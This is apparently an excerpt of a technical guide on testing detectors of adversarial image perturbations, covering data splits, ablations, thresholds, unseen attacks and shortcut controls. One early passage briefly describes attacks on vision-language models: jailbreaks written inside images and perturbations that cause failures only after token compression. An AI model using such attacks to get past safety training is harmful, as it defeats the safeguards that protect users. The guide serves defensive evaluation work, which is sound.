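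When the researchers optimised attacks against each detector in turn, the response-profile detector had an average AUC of 79.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 65.6% to 69.3% for four detectors based on distances between embeddings. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report consistently high AUCs for distance-based detectors, including against adaptive attacks, so the ranking may depend on how hard the attacker tries. The response-profile tests used three datasets of small images, 32 to 96 pixels on a side, so they provide little evidence about photographs that a model has to shrink or divide into tiles.

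Where to place a detector also depends on the kind of attack. *HiddenDetect* (2025) monitors a model's hidden states for jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make the model ignore its safety training. Some jailbreaks are harmful requests written in the image. These images contain no faint perturbation to preserve, so a detector trained on fine pixel detail would be unlikely to flag them.

Full-resolution input also takes these models more time and memory to process. They convert an image into tokens, the units that the language model processes, and a large image can produce a long sequence. Some systems therefore discard some of the tokens. *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes attacks that cause errors only after this step, while the model behaves normally with all its tokens. A detector that checks the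 model's behaviour on the complete set could pass such an image as clean, so it also needs to examine the remaining tokens.

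## Testing whether the training recipe works

So few published experiments isolate what an augmentation does to a perturbation detector that an engineer usually has to measure it. A high test score isn't enough, because a detector can also earn one by memorising photographs, a single attack or a file format. A sensible order of work is:

1. Divide the source photographs into groups before attacking any of them.
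2. Train a baseline without augmentation, then versions that each add one change, with several random seeds for each.
3. Set every detector's threshold on clean images kept aside for that purpose.
4. Test each version on budgets, attacks, target classifiers and processing steps that were absent from its training.
5. Run controls for shortcuts, and compare the results with a detector that needs no training.

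### Splitting by source image

All copies of a photograph, clean or attacked, belong in the same set when the data is split into training and test sets. Suppose a dataset holds one clean and four attacked copies of each photograph, and a program assigns 80% of the files to the training set at random. The chance that all five copies end up in the same set is 0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵, or about 33%, so about two-thirds of the photographs appear in both sets.

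If versions of the same photograph appear in both the training and test sets, the detector can classify some test images by recognising the photograph. If it trained on three attacked copies of a street scene, it may flag a fourth because it recognises the scene, which inflates the detection rate. If it trained only on the clean copy, it may pass an attacked one, which lowers the rate. All versions of a photograph should therefore go in the same set, as should crops from one large photograph and photographs taken seconds apart. *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* avoided the problem in its attack-identification experiment by keeping the dataset's original split and attacking the photographs in each part separately.

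The engineer needs four separate groups of images: training images, validation images for early stopping and for choosing between recipes, clean images for setting the threshold, and a final test set to use once. *A Few Large Shifts* trains its detector on clean images only, and still divides them into three groups: one to fit the detector, one to put its scores on a common scale, and one to set the threshold. The test images should also be new to the target classifier, because a classifier is often more confident about images it trained on, and attacks on those images may look different.

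### Adding one change at a time

The baseline uses no augmentation, one attack and one perturbation budget. Each further version changes one thing and keeps the same photographs, stopping rule and limit on training steps.

| Change to the baseline | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| Horizontal flips before the attack | Benefit of more varied pictures |
| 200-pixel crops without resizing | Benefit of varied positions, with pixel values intact |
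| Random resized crops before the attack | Effect of unusual clean images, with δ at full strength |
| Random resized crops after the attack | The same effect, plus any damage to δ |
| A new budget for each image | Benefit for faint perturbations |
| Weight decay | Benefit of a limit on overfitting |

The two versions with random resized crops can use the same clean images, so any difference between them must come from the attacked ones. Comparing them would directly measure how much worse a detector performs when cropping and resizing alter the perturbation, at least for one dataset and one set of attacks.

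One change can also make another more or less effective. Label smoothing, for example, may work better with a fixed budget than with a varied one. Six changes have 64 combinations, which is too many to train several times each. A smaller design tests the baseline, each change alone, the chosen recipe, and the recipe with each of its parts removed in turn. This needs at most 14 versions, or 70 training runs with five seeds each.

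Sometimes a method scores better in an ablation that removes the part its designers thought most important. In *Learning to Verify*, the verifier had a lower AUC than a version without the "signature" in the method's name. Both were tested on the same source images and target classes, and every attack was aimed at the version under test.

Several seeds are necessary because training runs can differ greatly, as the runs on attacked images did in the attack-identification experiment. If s is the standard deviation between runs and each recipe has n runs, the standard error of the difference between two recipes is

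s · √(2/n)

With s = 1.5 points and five runs each, that is 0.95 points, so a gain of one point could easily be chance.

Removing avoidable randomness from the test also helps. *GraphRectify* gives every method the same test images and the same random starting point for each attack, so no detector scores better because it was tested on an easier set of perturbations. Randomness in training can still affect the scores.

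### Choosing a threshold

A detector raises an alarm when its score exceeds a threshold, so its false-positive rate and detection rate both depend on that threshold. To compare recipes fairly, the engineer sets each detector's threshold to give the same false-positive rate, then compares detection rates. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) does this with a target false-positive rate of 2%, setting its threshold on a clean development set before testing.

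*A Few Large Shifts* gives an exact rule. Sort the scores of n clean images from lowest to highest, let α be the false-positive rate wanted, and use the score in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 1,000 images and a rate of 1%, k is 991, so nine of the clean images score above the threshold. If future clean images come from the same source as these, the rule keeps the expected false-positive rate at or below 1%.

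The false-positive rate for any one threshold can still miss the target. When the researchers set a threshold to flag 5% of 5,000 clean images and tested it on another 5,000, it flagged 5.58% (95% interval 4.98% to 6.25%). A miss of this size is unremarkable because both the threshold and the measured rate depend on which images were in each group.

#### What the alarms are worth

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low, but most inputs to a real system are probably clean. Suppose 1 image in 1,000 contains a perturbation and the detector catches 90% of those. Out of 100,000 images:

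- 100 contain a perturbation, and the detector flags 90 of them.
- 99,900 are clean, and the detector flags 999 of them.

Of the 1,089 flagged images, 90 (about 8%) contain a perturbation. On a test set that is half clean and half attacked, the same detector would be 94.5% accurate. Its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of its alarms to be correct.

A small test set can't confirm a rate that low. With N clean test images and a true rate p, the standard error of the measured rate is

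√( p(1 − p) / N )

For a false-alarm rate of 1% measured on 1,000 clean images, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points. If the engineer counts ten false alarms, a 95% interval for the true rate runs from roughly 0.5% to 1.8%, and the share of alarms that are correct could be from 5% to 14%. A count of zero is still compatible with a true rate of 0.3%. Measuring a rate of 0.1% to within a tenth of its value takes about 100,000 clean images. These are much easier to collect than attacked images because nobody has to run an attack.

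### Testing on unseen attacks, budgets and classifiers

Each test should change only one of the training conditions. If detection falls after the engineer switches to a new attack, a smaller perturbation budget and a different classifier at once, they can't tell which change caused the drop.

Researchers should test the detector at perturbation budgets below, inside and above the training range and report a detection rate for each. For example, a detector trained on perturbations of 2 to 8 grey levels might be tested at 1, 4 and 12. They should also state whether the detection rate covers every attacked image or only those that fooled the classifier.

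An attack counts as unseen only if it is absent from training. *NeuroTrace* (2026) trains one detector on a mixture of attacks and tests it on each of them, but calls the result "multi-attack robustness" because the detector has trained on examples of every attack. In a stricter test, it trains only on white-box attacks, where the attacker can use the classifier's gradients, and tests on black-box attacks, where the attacker has only its outputs. It also runs the reverse test. Yang and colleagues report 16 pairings of training and test attacks for FeatureLens, but four of these appear to use a mixed test set that includes the training attack, which would leave 12 in which the test attack is unseen.

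A detector can perform much worse on attacks that were not in its training data. *A Few Large Shifts* retested LID, a 2018 detector that uses distances between an image's activations and those of its nearest neighbours. On ImageNet photographs attacked with PGD, its AUC was 98.09% when PGD was among the training attacks and 52.56%, close to guessing, when it was not. For FGSM, the AUC fell only from 99.24% to 90.32%, so averaging the results for the two attacks would have hidden the failure on PGD.

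Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, found the same problem with averages for detectors of generated images. One detector had an overall AUC of 0.692, but its AUC across seven image generators ranged from 0.408, which is worse than guessing, to 0.931. They recommend reporting each generator separately and using the overall figure only as a summary. A table for a perturbation detector should likewise have a row for each attack and a column for each perturbation budget.

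A detector that takes pixels as input is easy to test with a new target classifier, because it needs only adversarial images made using that classifier. A detector that takes the classifier's features as input may need to be retrained or adapted first, and researchers should report which they did.

Switching classifiers can also change the perturbation budget by accident. Most classifiers rescale pixel values, commonly by dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.23. If an engineer mistakenly applies a budget of 8/255 to the rescaled values, the real change is only about 1.8 grey levels. *GraphRectify* converts the budget and step size for each dataset to avoid this. Engineers can quickly check for the mistake by measuring the largest pixel difference between each saved attacked image and its clean copy.

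### Keeping some transformations out of training

If a detector trained on JPEG images does well on JPEG images, the test shows only that it learned to handle JPEG. It doesn't measure how the detector will cope with a processing step that nobody anticipated. For that, the engineer needs a second version, trained without the transformations used in the test.

Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, give a clear example from factory inspection. Their classifier looks for products with missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. They tested it on photographs that they had darkened by up to 60% or shrunk by up to 15% within the frame. The full training recipe included brightness changes and shrinking over the same ranges, so they trained a second version without either. These are the AUCs:

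| Training recipe | Unaltered test images | Test images with random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| No brightness changes or shrinking | 93.2% | 92.5% |

Both versions lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, so the tolerance did not depend on training on the test conditions. Efe and Temizel base their claim of robustness on the second version only. The overlapping augmentations raised accuracy by 1.7 points on unaltered images and 1.6 on altered ones, but each version was trained with a single seed, and a difference of that size could be partly chance. Efe and Temizel repeated the random assignment of changes to test images 100 times, which averages out chance variation in the test but not in the training.

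The second version's training kept blur, noise, JPEG compression and a step that halves the resolution, and Efe and Temizel acknowledge that such augmentations may have contributed to its robustness. The same problem arises with perturbation detectors, because training with blur partly prepares them for resizing. Holding out a whole family of related transformations is better than holding out a single setting. Testing at JPEG quality 85 after training at 75 and 95, for example, barely tests an unseen transformation. Missing parts are also much easier to preserve than a faint pixel pattern, so the study is a good model for designing the test but can't be used to predict how a perturbation detector will perform.

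#### One threshold for mixed inputs

Efe and Temizel also tested older detectors, and separated two reasons why they failed. They first calculated the AUC within each condition, such as images darkened by 40%, and then the AUC for a mixture of all conditions:

| Detector | Unaltered images | Average within altered conditions | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 97.7% | 75.0% | 68.1% |
| SALAD | 96.4% | 85.6% | 62.3% |

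CSAD lost most of its performance within individual conditions, so it had become worse at telling good products from faulty ones. SALAD still ranked images fairly well within each condition, but darkening or shrinking an image shifted its score, so a good product in a dark photograph could score higher than a faulty one in a bright photograph. If the system knew which condition each image came from, using a separate threshold for each condition would recover much of SALAD's loss but little of CSAD's.

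A perturbation detector on a public website receives a similar mixture of compressed, resized and untouched files. An engineer who reports only an AUC for each processing step could miss the kind of failure SALAD had. Testing on the mixture with a single threshold would reveal it.

### Controls for shortcuts

#### File formats and processing

Some of the clearest examples of shortcuts come from detectors of AI-generated images. *AEROBLADE* (2024) used two sets of reconstruction errors, which are images of the difference between a picture and a generator's attempt to reproduce it. Every picture was generated, but one set was labelled "real". After that set was converted to JPEG, an existing detector classified it as real, so the file format alone determined the result. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) tested detectors trained on JPEG photographs and uncompressed generated images. Their accuracy on uncompressed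 photographs was 80.4%, and compressing those photographs to quality 60 raised it to 100%.

Zhou and Wang found in 2026 that differences in file format between real and generated images can still distort conclusions about robustness. Strong JPEG compression seemed to improve one detector, raising its AUC from 0.740 to 0.762. But the real photographs in the test set were already JPEGs and the generated images were not, so the compression affected the two classes differently. First compressing every image at quality 95 halved the apparent gain, and almost all of the rest came from one generator. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) describes building a fairer test set either by using uncompressed files for both classes or by compressing the generated images about as much as the real ones.

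A simple control for a perturbation detector is to run the whole attack program with a perturbation budget of zero. The output should match the clean copy pixel for pixel. If it doesn't, the engineer can train a detector to separate these outputs from the clean copies, since neither set contains a perturbation. Its accuracy should be about 50%, with a standard error of 1.6 points on 1,000 test images. Accuracy above 55% suggests that the sets differ in a way a detector could use as a shortcut.

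A zero-budget run misses faults that appear only when pixel values change, such as unrounded values or a black border that is no longer black in attacked images. Running random noise through the same code can reveal these faults.

#### Random noise

Random noise added to clean images as a control should match the adversarial perturbation in size, and the detector should flag the noisy images about as often as ordinary clean ones. *When Not to Classify* (2017) used an early version of this control in its tests on handwritten digits, adding Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the FGSM perturbations. It omitted the control for CIFAR-10 on the grounds that colour photographs are already noisy.

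Kalaria and colleagues reported noise as a separate test class in 2021. The ideal AUC for this class is 0.5, which means the detector doesn't separate noisy images from clean ones. On handwritten digits, their detector scored 0.52, an older one called MagNet scored 0.61, and a score based on PuVAE, an image-purification method, reached 0.72. The test was lenient because their uniform noise was weaker than their FGSM perturbations.

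If the engineer has already trained on noisy images labelled "clean", the control needs a different kind of noise. *Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that adding Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) and compression to the clean class greatly reduced false alarms on those three. This is useful if the deployed system will receive such images, but it doesn't show how the detector would treat camera grain.

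#### Clean images with every processing step

The tests should also apply each planned resize, compression setting and filter to clean images and measure the false-positive rate for each. If a detector catches 95% of attacked images after JPEG compression but also flags 60% of clean JPEGs, it is mostly detecting the compression.

*A Few Large Shifts* found that a threshold set on ordinary images could flag far too many clean images after a severe change in the inputs. Resetting it on representative clean images brought the false-positive rate to between 4.50% and 5.36% for five such changes, against a target of 5%. A higher threshold also lets more attacks through, so the engineer has to measure the detection rate again.

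### A baseline that needs no training

A trained detector should do better than a simple measure of how rough an image is. Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, proposes such a measure. In simplified form it is

T(x) = (sum of squared brightness gradients) / (sum of squared pixel values)

Large areas of most photographs are smooth, so T is usually low. FGSM and PGD add small changes almost everywhere, which raise the gradients much more than they raise the pixel values. Corbino estimates the gradients with mimetic operators, formulas that combine differences between several neighbouring pixels and are as accurate at the edges of the image as elsewhere. Higher-order versions use more pixels. The calculation needs neither attacked images nor access to the target classifier.

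On a photograph of peppers, with a budget of 16/255, FGSM raised T to 4.1–5.0 times its clean value, and PGD raised it to 1.9–2.2 times. The higher figures came from the higher-order formulas. A smooth wave with the same maximum change left T within 1% of its clean value, so T responds to fine texture and would miss a coarse perturbation.

The evidence comes from that one photograph and one classifier. Corbino suggests setting the threshold from a set of clean images but reports no false-positive rate and no test with random noise, which would probably also raise T. A clean picture of grass or gravel could easily have a higher T than the attacked peppers.

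The large budget of 16/255 also makes detection easier. If the perturbation's gradients are unrelated to the photograph's, their energy adds to that of the photograph's gradients and grows with the square of the budget. By that estimate, using the lowest-order formula, FGSM at 8/255 would raise T to about 1.8 times its clean value, and PGD would raise it to about 1.2 times. At 4/255, T would rise to about 1.2 and 1.06 times its clean value, respectively, and ordinary differences between photographs would probably hide these increases.

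T is still a usable baseline despite these weaknesses. The engineer can calculate it for the same test images, set its threshold to match the trained detector's false-positive rate, and compare detection rates. If the trained detector does no better, it has probably learned little more than how to measure roughness. The caption-based method in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* could serve as a second baseline.

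Corbino also acknowledges that an attacker could deliberately keep T low if they accepted a larger perturbation or a lower success rate. A detector that succeeds against fixed attacks may still fail against an attacker who knows about it.

### Finding the cause of a failure

The table lists common symptoms. Most have more than one possible cause, so the checks are there to narrow them down.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Checks |
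|---|---|---|
| High training accuracy, but failure at small budgets | Training at one large budget, or resizing and rounding that erased faint perturbations | Plot detection rate against budget, and compare clean and attacked copies after augmentation |
| Accuracy collapses after a one-pixel shift | Dependence on a fixed pixel grid, or success labels that are now wrong | Shift clean and attacked images by 1 to 8 pixels, and rerun the target classifier |
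| Almost perfect accuracy within the first few hundred steps | A difference in format, rounding or borders | Run the attack program with a budget of zero, then with random noise |
| Many alarms on noisy clean images | The detector measures roughness | Test with noise of matched size, and compare the scores with T |
| Compression seems to improve detection | Clean and attacked images have different compression histories | Compress both classes identically and test again |
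| Good AUC for each processing step, but many false alarms in use | Scores that shift with the processing | Test on a mixture with one threshold |
| Loss stays near 0.69 | Perturbations too faint to learn from, or an unsuitable learning rate | Train without augmentation at a larger budget |
| Good detection with one target classifier only | Patterns specific to that classifier, or a budget in the wrong units | Measure the largest pixel change, then add a second classifier to training |
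| Large differences between seeds | Unstable training, or too little data | Lower the learning rate, and report every run |

If detection falls after a shift of one pixel, the results at larger shifts help narrow down the cause. If detection recovers at a shift of eight pixels, the detector probably relies on JPEG's 8-by-8 blocks. If it recovers at every even shift, that suggests the network's filters move in steps of two. If it stays low at every shift, the attacks may have stopped fooling the classifier, which matters when the labels depend on attack success or the detector reads the classifier's features.
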